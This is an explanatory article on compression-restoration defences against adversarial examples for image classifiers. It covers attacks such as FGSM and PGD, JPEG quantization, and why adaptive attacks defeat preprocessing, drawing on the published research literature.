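# Compression-restoration defences against adversarial examples

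## What are adversarial examples, and where do preprocessing defences act?

Compression-restoration defences protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The defence first degrades the image, often with lossy compression such as JPEG, to try to remove the attacker's changes. A restoration network then rebuilds a natural-looking image, which is passed to the classifier. These methods are a type of preprocessing defence, meaning that they alter the input without changing the classifier.

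The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to the photograph and gave the result to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. The pattern changed the colour values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, too little for a person to notice. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (recounted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

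Let f be the classifier, x a clean image (one that no attacker has altered) and y its correct label. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call x′ an adversarial example if the distance between x′ and x is small and f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, f(x′) must also equal a label t that the attacker has picked. The definition assumes that the small change doesn't alter what the picture shows. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, include this assumption as a formal condition by treating a human annotator as a second classifier whose answer must stay the same.

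Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the large number of input values. A linear model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.01 (an illustrative figure), the sum moves by about 47. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.12, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for similar arithmetic to apply. On this account, the harm comes from the perturbation's alignment with the classifier, so a defence that disrupts this alignment may succeed even if some of the perturbation remains.

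### Perturbation budgets

The largest change that an attacker may make is the perturbation budget, written ε. Two ways of measuring it dominate work on images, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both on pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

L∞ distance = max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

L2 distance = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

An L∞ budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values change. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels. For example, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers write budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 as decimals, roughly 0.016, 0.031 and 0.063.

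The L2 distance measures the total change. If an attacker turns a single value from black to white, the L∞ and L2 distances both equal 1, which is the largest possible L∞ distance but a very small L2 distance for a whole photograph. Moving all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of only 0.031 but an L2 distance of about 12. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) divides the L2 distance by the norm of the original image, while other researchers divide it by the number of pixels or leave it as it is. L2 budgets of 0.005 in one table and 5 in another may therefore differ less than they seem to.

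Perturbation budgets must be small for a robustness test to be meaningful. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who can shift every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. Real attackers also need not respect an L∞ limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend their use, arguing that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

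### How attackers compute the change

Most attacks rely on the gradient of the loss. The loss L is the quantity that training drives down, and it is high when the classifier favours a wrong label. Its gradient with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, computes this gradient once and moves every value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

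x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of its permitted range. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let each value change by up to 8 levels, using 7 or 20 steps of 2 levels each. A value that starts at its original level and always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps. The later steps matter for values whose gradient changes sign along the way, which FGSM cannot correct for.

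When Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture depends on informative gradients, which a preprocessing step may not provide.

Two other attacks recur in the literature on compression, and both look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. DeepFool approximates the classifier's decision boundary by a flat surface, moves the image onto it, and repeats. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the squared L2 distance from the original image plus a penalty that stays positive until some wrong class outscores the original one.

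### Changing the classifier or changing its input

Adversarial training is the main way of changing the classifier. Its developers make adversarial examples against the model during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation δ within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the parameters θ on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version of this with FGSM on handwritten digits, which cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness against PGD, and they trained on PGD examples instead.

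Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and the classifier's owner must retrain it. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. A wide network reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 after normal training but 87.3% after adversarial training. Ferrari, Becattini and colleagues write in *(Compress and Restore)N*, a 2022 paper on repeated JPEG compression and restoration, that a model trained on one type of adversarial noise may perform poorly on another.

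A preprocessing defence puts a transformation g in front of the classifier f, so that the complete system computes f(g(x)). Guo and colleagues tested a simple g that rounds each pixel value to 3 bits, which leaves 8 of the 256 levels and removes many small changes. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) write in *Keep It Real* that the approach is attractive because the same g can serve any classifier without retraining. A company that buys a classifier it cannot retrain could still install such a filter.

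Preprocessing is not completely independent of the classifier. Guo and colleagues got their best results when they retrained the classifier on transformed images. The defence also applies g to every image, because it cannot identify the altered ones in advance, so clean images lose any detail that g destroys.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of f and g, including their parameters. A grey-box attacker, as Guo and colleagues use the term, knows the architecture and parameters of f but is unaware of g. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge of the model, and either queries it or builds adversarial examples on a different model, which often work on the target model too.

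Papers use "black-box" and "grey-box" differently, which has caused confusion, particularly about preprocessing. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses the terms as Guo and colleagues do. Räber and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's gradients but does not know of the defence, which Guo and colleagues call "grey-box". Räber and colleagues' "grey-box" attacker knows the defence and can run images through it, but cannot compute gradients through it.

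White-box evaluation has become the most common setting because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. They regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect success against other attackers. Guo's transformations support this view. The best stopped 60% of strong grey-box attacks, but within months *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported that an attacker could bypass each transformation.

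### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the system classifies correctly with the defence in place. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An experiment by Räber and colleagues shows why the attack and budget must be stated in full. They put JPEG compression in front of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and attacked this system in several ways, with ten steps per attack.

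| Attacker | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean accuracy) | 70.30% | 70.30% |
| Unaware of JPEG; runs PGD on the classifier alone | 65.68% | 60.76% |
| Aware of JPEG; runs PGD through a smooth version of it | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Aware of JPEG; takes gradients from a network that imitates it (a form of BPDA) | 5.19% | 0.24% |

The attack in the last row leaves the defended system classifying about one image in 400 correctly. At the same budget, the attack that gives the 60.76% figure lowers accuracy by less than ten points, so that figure alone would be misleading. The number of steps also matters. When Räber and colleagues ran 400 white-box steps on 5,000 images, accuracy was 0.02% (one image) at 8/255 and only 1.44% even at 2/255.

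Adversarially trained classifiers show the same dependence. For the CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, an author could honestly report any of three scores as accuracy under attack. At a budget of 8 levels, the network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, and 86.0% against PGD examples that Mądry and colleagues had made on a normally trained copy of the network.

Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack may find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed. Defensive distillation, an early method that retrains a classifier on softened labels, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image. Tramèr and colleagues later weakened all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all the original papers had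 included attacks designed for the defence they proposed.

The choice of test images can also change the figures. Ferrari and colleagues test only on images that the undefended classifier gets right, so their baseline is 100%, whereas Räber and colleagues count mistakes on clean images as failures of the system. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing attack success rates across different assumptions about the attacker. This warning applies fully to preprocessing, where an attacker's knowledge of g can change the results by more than 60 percentage points.

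To withstand a knowledgeable attacker, a preprocessing defence has to remove the perturbation or at least stop it from misleading the classifier. Removing it also removes some of the image, which then has to be restored. Ferrari and colleagues therefore describe removing or "substituting" perturbations, and use a generative network to restore what JPEG has discarded. They train that network without adversarial examples so that the defence does not depend on a particular attack. As a result, its training covers damage from compression but not from an attacker.

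## Why does compression remove some adversarial perturbations?

Lossy compression saves space by storing an approximation of an image, and a small perturbation can disappear in the approximation. Researchers have tested JPEG most often. Its designers chose what to discard based on what people would notice, so any protection it gives a classifier is a side effect. *The JPEG Still Picture Compression Standard* (Wallace, 1991) presents it as a standard for photographs and similar images, with uses such as desktop publishing and medical imaging.

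### How JPEG works

A JPEG encoder first converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Many encoders also store the colour channels at a lower resolution, because people see little fine detail in colour. The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. Each coefficient C(u,v) gives the amount of one pattern:

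C(u,v) = λᵤ λᵥ Σₘ Σₙ x(m,n) · cos((2m+1)uπ/16) · cos((2n+1)vπ/16)

Here m and n run from 0 to 7 and give a value's position in the block. The factor λ is √(1/8) when its index is 0, and 1/2 otherwise. The coefficient C(0,0) is eight times the block's average. As u and v grow, the patterns alternate faster, so the coefficients with the highest u and v describe the finest detail. The transform loses no information, since its inverse returns the original 64 values.

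The encoder next divides each coefficient by a step size s and rounds the result to a whole number. A table holds the 64 step sizes, with larger steps for most of the fine patterns. The quality factor, from 1 to 100, scales the whole table, and lower values give larger steps. The encoder packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. To reconstruct the image, a decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size, inverts the DCT and converts the colours back. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) note in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* that rounding is the only step that removes information, leaving aside the colour conversion.

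### Rounding can erase a perturbation or enlarge it

Suppose a coefficient in a clean image is 37 and its step size is 16. An attacker adds either 2 or 4 to the coefficient.

| Coefficient | Divided by 16 | Rounded | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (clean) | 2.31 | 2 | 32 |
| 39 (perturbation of +2) | 2.44 | 2 | 32 |
| 41 (perturbation of +4) | 2.56 | 3 | 48 |

Rounding changes every coefficient between 24 and 40 to 32, so the perturbation of 2 vanishes. The perturbation of 4 pushes the coefficient over the boundary at 40, so the reconstructed value differs from the clean one by 16, four times the original perturbation.

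JPEG removes some adversarial perturbations because many clean coefficients sit well away from a rounding boundary. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier measurements showing that each coefficient clusters around zero, with a spread that differs from pattern to pattern. The coefficients of fine patterns in photographs are mostly small. With a step of 16, rounding sets everything between −8 and 8 to zero, which also removes a small perturbation of a small coefficient. If clean coefficients were spread evenly between the boundaries, rounding would give no protection on average. A perturbation of 4 would vanish three times out of four and grow to 16 the fourth time, so the average change would still be 4.

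Research on protecting photographs from AI image generators, which also uses small perturbations, has found that compression removes fine patterns more than coarse ones. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) reports that at quality 50, about 95% of a block's average survives, as does 80–90% of the coarsest patterns, but only 15–20% of the finest. A change must move a coefficient by at least one level to survive, so the method in *DCT-Shield* (2025) adds its changes in whole levels after the rounding step.

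A perturbation that crosses some boundaries may still lose its effect. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) compares images altered to disrupt the training of an image generator with their clean originals. Before compression, the distribution of pixel differences had two peaks. After JPEG compression at quality 25, it had a single bell-shaped peak and looked like random error. Random error should damage a classifier much less than an adversarial perturbation of similar size, because random error is not aligned with the classifier's weights.

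### JPEG against small and large perturbations

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) ran an early test of JPEG compression as a defence. They reasoned that image datasets consist mostly of JPEG files, and that nothing in training ensures a classifier will work properly on images unlike those it learned from. An adversarial perturbation probably moves an image away from the set of JPEG-like images, and compressing the image again might move it back.

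One study used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier, on every image in the validation set, then compressed the adversarial examples at quality 75. The perturbations were computed without accounting for the compression. OverFeat's accuracy on clean images was 58%.

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
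| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression restored 25 of the 35 percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack at the smallest perturbation budget, but only 8 of 49 at the largest. In one example, a perturbation with a budget of 1/255 changed the classifier's label for a lizard from "agama" to "rock crab". After compression, the classifier labelled it "agama" again with 96% confidence.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect as JPEG. They took the change that JPEG had made to each adversarial example, shuffled it at random across the image, and added the result to the adversarial example instead. Accuracy at 1/255 fell from 23% without any defence to 7%. JPEG's changes therefore have to be in the right places to partly cancel the perturbation.

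Dziugaite and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG reverses small perturbations. Rounding may be the reason. The DCT preserves the sum of the squared values, so a perturbation that changes every pixel value by ε levels and spreads evenly over the 64 patterns changes a typical coefficient by about ε. With a step of 16, a coefficient near zero has to change by 8 before it rounds to a different value, so a change of 1 will rarely be enough, but a change of 10 often will.

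They concluded that JPEG is "far from a solution", because even their largest perturbations were barely visible to an untrained eye. Their attack also took only one step and was not designed to get around the defence. The JPEG-aware attacks that Räber and colleagues ran were far more damaging.

Aydemir and colleagues tested whether JPEG2000, a better compressor than JPEG, would also be a better defence for the Inception v3 classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet images. JPEG2000 replaces JPEG's DCT with a wavelet transform, which describes the image at several scales and needs no 8 × 8 blocks. At the strongest compression available, accuracy against FGSM with a budget of 5 levels was 63.4% with JPEG2000, 47.5% with JPEG and 22.1% without compression. But JPEG2000 also compressed the images further, to about 5 KB compared with 9 to 11.5 KB for JPEG. When the researchers matched the two formats for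 distortion, neither was consistently better, so much of JPEG2000's advantage may come from discarding more of the image.

### Choosing step sizes for a classifier

*Feature Distillation* keeps the structure of JPEG but changes the quantization step sizes. Liu and colleagues measured FGSM perturbations in the DCT coefficients of ImageNet images and found them spread almost evenly over all 64 patterns. Standard JPEG uses small steps for coarse patterns, so it leaves much of the perturbation in place. Lowering the quality factor enlarges every step but also removes fine detail that the classifier uses.

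They first worked out how large a step would have to be. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, no coefficient can change by more than 8ε. The extreme case is a perturbation that raises all 64 values in a block by ε, which raises C(0,0) by 8ε. A change disappears in rounding if it is smaller than half a step, provided that the clean coefficient lies exactly on a multiple of the step. This gives the rule:

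s > 16ε

The coefficient of 37 in the earlier example does not meet this condition, which is why a change of only 4 could grow. Liu and colleagues address this by compressing the image twice. The camera applies the new step sizes when it takes the picture, which changes 37 to 32 before any attacker sees it. If the attacker then adds 4, the second compression turns 36 back into 32. In tests with five FGSM budgets, the step sizes at which accuracy reached 100% closely matched the rule.

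Liu and colleagues next tried to protect the information that the classifier needs. They argued that a pattern's influence on the classifier depends on both the size of its coefficient and the importance of the pixels involved. They measured how widely each coefficient varied across clean images and gave the 15 most variable patterns a step of 20 and the other 49 a step of 30. This variation is only a proxy for what the classifier uses, because the procedure ranks the patterns without using the classifier's gradients.

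The MobileNet classifier's average accuracy against six attacks that did not account for the defence was 3.5% without protection and 21% with JPEG at quality 90. *Feature Distillation* raised it to 56% with one pass and 91% with two, while clean accuracy fell by one point. With one pass, accuracy against FGSM was only 13%. An attack on Inception v3 that accounted for the defence reduced single-pass accuracy to 10% at these step sizes.

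The two-pass result depends on a trusted camera that compresses the picture before the attacker can alter it. An attacker who uploads their own file can choose coefficients close to a rounding boundary. The perturbation budgets were also small. At the now common budget of 8/255, the rule requires steps above 128, which would set every coefficient smaller than 64 to zero.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency noise?

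A common explanation for JPEG's success is that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise (fine patterns that alternate quickly from pixel to pixel), which JPEG removes. Aydemir and colleagues drew this conclusion from their accuracy figures. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, object that a filter's success does not show which frequencies the perturbation occupied. Researchers also cannot fairly test the opposite case by removing the low frequencies, because this removes much of what identifies the object.

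Direct measurements give the explanation some support. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used PGD to attack a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the perturbations were "high-frequency" by comparison. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that on ImageNet classifiers the power of PGD perturbations rose towards the high frequencies. However, they added up the power over all orientations, and there are more components at high frequencies than at low ones, so a perfectly even perturbation would also produce a rising curve.

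Attacks can also alter low frequencies, so a filter that removes only high frequencies may not fully restore accuracy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested every filter cut-off on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40% as the filter let more of the image through, then fell to zero. With a very strict filter, accuracy was almost the same on adversarial and clean images, because the filter had removed much of the useful detail along with the attack. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial examples than on clean images even when only low frequencies remained.

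The frequencies to which a classifier is most sensitive also depend on its training data. Maiya and colleagues measured how strongly a classifier's output responds to each frequency in a perturbation. The response was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet. The difference persisted when they changed the network and when they shrank the ImageNet pictures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports that a standard ImageNet model relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the perturbation's frequencies to the dataset and the model together. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) uses wavelets and finds most of the perturbation in the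 upper part of the low-frequency band, but reports that no decomposition tried could separate it completely from the image.

The most serious difficulty for a defence is that the attacker can choose the perturbation's frequencies. Some of the high-frequency content in ordinary L∞ attacks comes from taking the sign of a smooth gradient, which creates sharp edges. The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches an image generator's internal representation instead of changing pixels directly, and its perturbations lie mostly at very low frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests PGD on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, at a budget of 8/255. Attacks restricted to low or to high frequencies had success rates within four percentage points of each other.

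Yin and colleagues argued that nobody should expect JPEG to withstand a worst-case attack. Their CIFAR-10 classifier made errors when they added noise at almost any single frequency except the very lowest, so they expected an attacker who searched the low frequencies to find adversarial examples easily.

Training the classifier to rely on low frequencies helps only a little. Shao and colleagues scrambled the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The resulting classifiers relied much more on low frequencies, but their robustness to PGD was the same or slightly better.

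Using large steps for the coarse patterns too would lose much of the picture, because these patterns carry most of it. When Maiya and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet.

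## Why replace what compression removes?

To deal with the damage that strong compression does, a defender can retrain the classifier on damaged images, accept more errors, or repair each image before classifying it. Ferrari and colleagues argue for repair, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A defence succeeds if it prevents the wrong label, or if it forces the attacker to use a perturbation that people can easily see.
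2. Informed attackers can get around mild transformations, so the defence needs strong compression.
3. Strong compression leaves artefacts, which cause errors of their own.
4. Classifiers tolerate some kinds of damage, such as mild JPEG artefacts, because they met them in training.
5. The defence should therefore swap the perturbation for a change that the classifier ignores.

Robust accuracy at a fixed budget measures only whether the defence prevents the wrong label, because the budget keeps the perturbation small. To find out whether a defence makes attacks visible, a tester has to raise the budget until the attack works and then check whether people notice it. Visibility helps only if somebody looks at the images, since an unattended filter that sorts uploads would still act on the wrong label.

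The case for strong compression depends on how the attacker computes gradients. A common form of BPDA assumes that JPEG returns its input unchanged, which works as long as the output stays close to the input. Ferrari and colleagues found that compressing at quality 5 changes the image enough to disrupt this approximation, but also sharply reduces accuracy on clean images. An attacker with a better approximation of JPEG, such as the JPEG-imitating network that Räber and colleagues used, doesn't need the output to stay close to the input.

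The claim about tolerance holds for moderate compression. ResNet-50 kept the right label for 99.4% of 1,000 correctly classified images after JPEG compression at quality 40. However, it was not trained on images from a restoration network, so the argument also depends on restored images resembling ordinary photographs closely enough for the classifier to treat them alike.

### Moving an image back among natural images

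Write c for the compressor and r for the restorer, so that the whole preprocessing step is g(x) = r(c(x)). Ferrari and colleagues describe the two parts as mappings between sets of images:

c : adversarial images → compressed images

r : compressed images → natural images

One explanation for these defences treats natural images as a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Most arrays look like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space. In this view, an attack moves an image off the surface and the defence returns it.

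Ferrari and colleagues compare restoration with adversarial training, which they describe as "enlarging" the set of images that the classifier has learned. Adversarial training changes the classifier and requires examples from some attack. Restoration changes the image instead, which requires only a model of natural images. But it leaves the classifier's weaknesses in place, so the defence works only if attackers cannot exploit them through g.

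An earlier defence, *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), used the manifold idea more literally. It trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on clean images. A GAN consists of a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. To defend a classifier, *Defense-GAN* searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², where x is the input image, and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. The classifier therefore receives only images that the generator can produce.

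To support the method, Samangouei and colleagues showed mathematically that if the generator has enough capacity and its training converges to the true distribution, the average distance from a clean image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero. They hypothesised, but did not prove, that the method removes adversarial noise, reasoning that the noise follows a different distribution from the training images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later reported adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. Ferrari and colleagues accept that this applies to their restorer too, and expect their defence to make such examples harder to find, but not to eliminate them.

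The restorer is trained on compressed clean images but applied to compressed adversarial ones. Both are JPEG files, but nothing guarantees that they have the same statistics or that the restorer's output lies on the manifold. The restorer that Ferrari and colleagues trained computes a correction and adds it to the compressed image, so any perturbation that survives JPEG also reaches the output unless the correction happens to cancel it.

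### When two images compress to the same code

The defence completely stops an attack when a clean image x and its adversarial version x′ compress to the same code, so that c(x) = c(x′). A deterministic restorer, which always gives the same output for the same input, then produces r(c(x)) = r(c(x′)), so the classifier gives both images the same label. Compression alone would stop the attack in this case, because the classifier would receive identical pictures even without a restorer. The restorer can still improve accuracy by making the compressed picture easier to classify.

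Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied when such agreement is possible. Their defence replaces each pixel with the nearest value in a short list of permitted values. It worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly close to black (0) or white (1). If only those two values are permitted, the boundary between them is 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3, which still rounds to 0. For such data, Chen, Wu and colleagues could compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy against every attack within that limit.

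The defence failed against BPDA on CIFAR-10, even when Chen, Wu and colleagues fitted the list of permitted values to the dataset. Colour photographs contain pixels of every shade, so many lie near a boundary between permitted values, wherever the defender draws the boundaries. Fewer permitted values would leave fewer boundaries to cross but would also destroy detail that the classifier needs. Chen, Wu and colleagues write that their argument extends to defences that work on patches of pixels, which would seem to include JPEG with its 8 × 8 blocks.

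A clean photograph and its perturbed copy are very unlikely to match exactly after rounding. If a perturbation left 99.9% of 150,528 coefficients unchanged, about 150 would still differ. The restorer would then receive two different inputs, and the defence would depend on whether it smoothed away, preserved or enlarged the difference.

### Detail that the restorer cannot recover

A restorer can make a picture look complete, but it cannot find out what the compressor threw away. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, prove a version of this for classification. Let X be the original image, Y the degraded one and X̂ the restored one, and let e be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on each. Then:

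e(X) ≤ e(Y) ≤ e(X̂)

Degrading an image can only raise the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve or leave it unchanged, and restoration cannot undo an increase. Losing information leaves this minimum unchanged if the compressor never gives the same output to two images that the best classifier would label differently.

Suppose that 70 pictures of wolves and 30 of huskies all compress to the same code. The best possible guess is "wolf", which is wrong 30% of the time, and a restorer that always draws a wolf has the same error rate. A restorer that draws wolves and huskies at random in the original 70:30 proportion shows the wrong animal in 42% of its pictures, because it draws a husky for 30% of the wolves and a wolf for 70% of the huskies (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42). Those pictures could still look completely natural, and a perfect classifier would confidently label them with the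 wrong animal.

Restoration can still help an existing classifier, because that classifier is rarely the best possible one for compressed images. It learned from ordinary photographs and may do better on images that resemble them. But when the type of degradation is known, Liu, Zhang and Xiong recommend skipping restoration and using a classifier trained on images degraded in the same way. A defender who chooses the JPEG settings knows the degradation, so a restorer is useful mainly when the classifier's owner cannot or will not retrain it.

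### Perturbations made of useful patterns

The manifold picture treats a perturbation as something foreign to natural images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations often consist of patterns that occur in natural images and predict their labels. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature φ as any numerical measurement of an image, scaled to average zero. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

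useful: average of y · φ(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of [ min over allowed δ of y · φ(x + δ) ] > 0

Useful features that fail the second condition are non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot see.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a new classifier on images that looked mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. An image of a dog might be labelled "cat", with only the perturbation to connect it to cats. They then tested the new classifier on unaltered images with their true labels.

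| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% |

Random guessing would give 10%. The 43.7% is the more striking result, because the visible content of those training images pointed consistently to the wrong class. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that learned to recognise dogs by sight would mislabel dogs in the test. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

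Adversarial patterns that also occur in natural images are a serious problem for a restorer that learns to reproduce such images. If cat photographs contain a faint pattern that predicts "cat", a faithful restorer should keep that pattern or recreate it from what remains after compression. When an attacker adds the same pattern to a photograph of a dog, the restorer may have no way to distinguish it from natural detail. Compression may still remove the pattern, but a classifier that relies on such patterns will then lose accuracy on clean images.

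In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained classifier. They made each one by adjusting an unrelated image until that classifier represented it almost identically to an original training image. A new classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy both with and without attacks. Removing the right features can therefore give robustness. But this method needed a robust classifier to select the features and a new classifier trained on what was left, and a restorer trained only to reproduce clean photographs has neither.

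Robust and non-robust features may also be difficult to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes some non-robust features as small patterns entangled with robust ones, and others as independent artefacts of the dataset. A restorer could hardly remove an entangled pattern without affecting the visible feature it belongs to.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built perturbations from which a new classifier learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one model. A restorer might remove these more easily, since they need not resemble anything in natural images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, reasoning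 that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. For a defender, the classifier's reliance on these patterns matters more than whether they count as real features.

### The price of realistic detail

A restorer has to choose between staying close to the original and looking natural. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove that it generally cannot do both perfectly when the degraded image leaves some doubt about the original. They measure distortion as the average difference Δ between original and restored images. They measure realism by the distance d between the distributions of natural and restored images, written p_X and p_X̂, where a smaller distance means greater realism. The best realism available at a distortion of no more than D is:

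P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to average Δ(X, X̂) ≤ D

P(D) never rises as D grows, so a restorer at this limit can improve realism only by accepting more distortion. The result holds for any distortion measure, although the trade-off tends to be milder for measures that capture what a picture shows.

If compression leaves a pixel's original value equally likely to have been 0 or 100, a restorer that minimises squared error outputs 50. Its average squared error is 2,500, but the original pixel could not have had that value. Across a whole image, such averages look like blur. A realistic restorer instead outputs 0 or 100 at random. It is right half the time and wrong by 100 otherwise, so its average squared error is 5,000. Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest possible average squared error.

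Intermediate choices cost less. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula from earlier work for the lowest squared error at each level of realism:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

Here D* is the error of the blurry average, P* is that average's distance from the natural distribution, and P is the distance the defender will accept. In the pixel example, D* is 2,500 and P* is 50. Halving the distance to 25 raises the error to only 3,125, but reducing it to zero adds another 1,875. A modest amount of invented detail therefore adds little error, while perfect realism doubles it. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) cautions that some such results do not carry over to designing a compressor, which must also limit file size.

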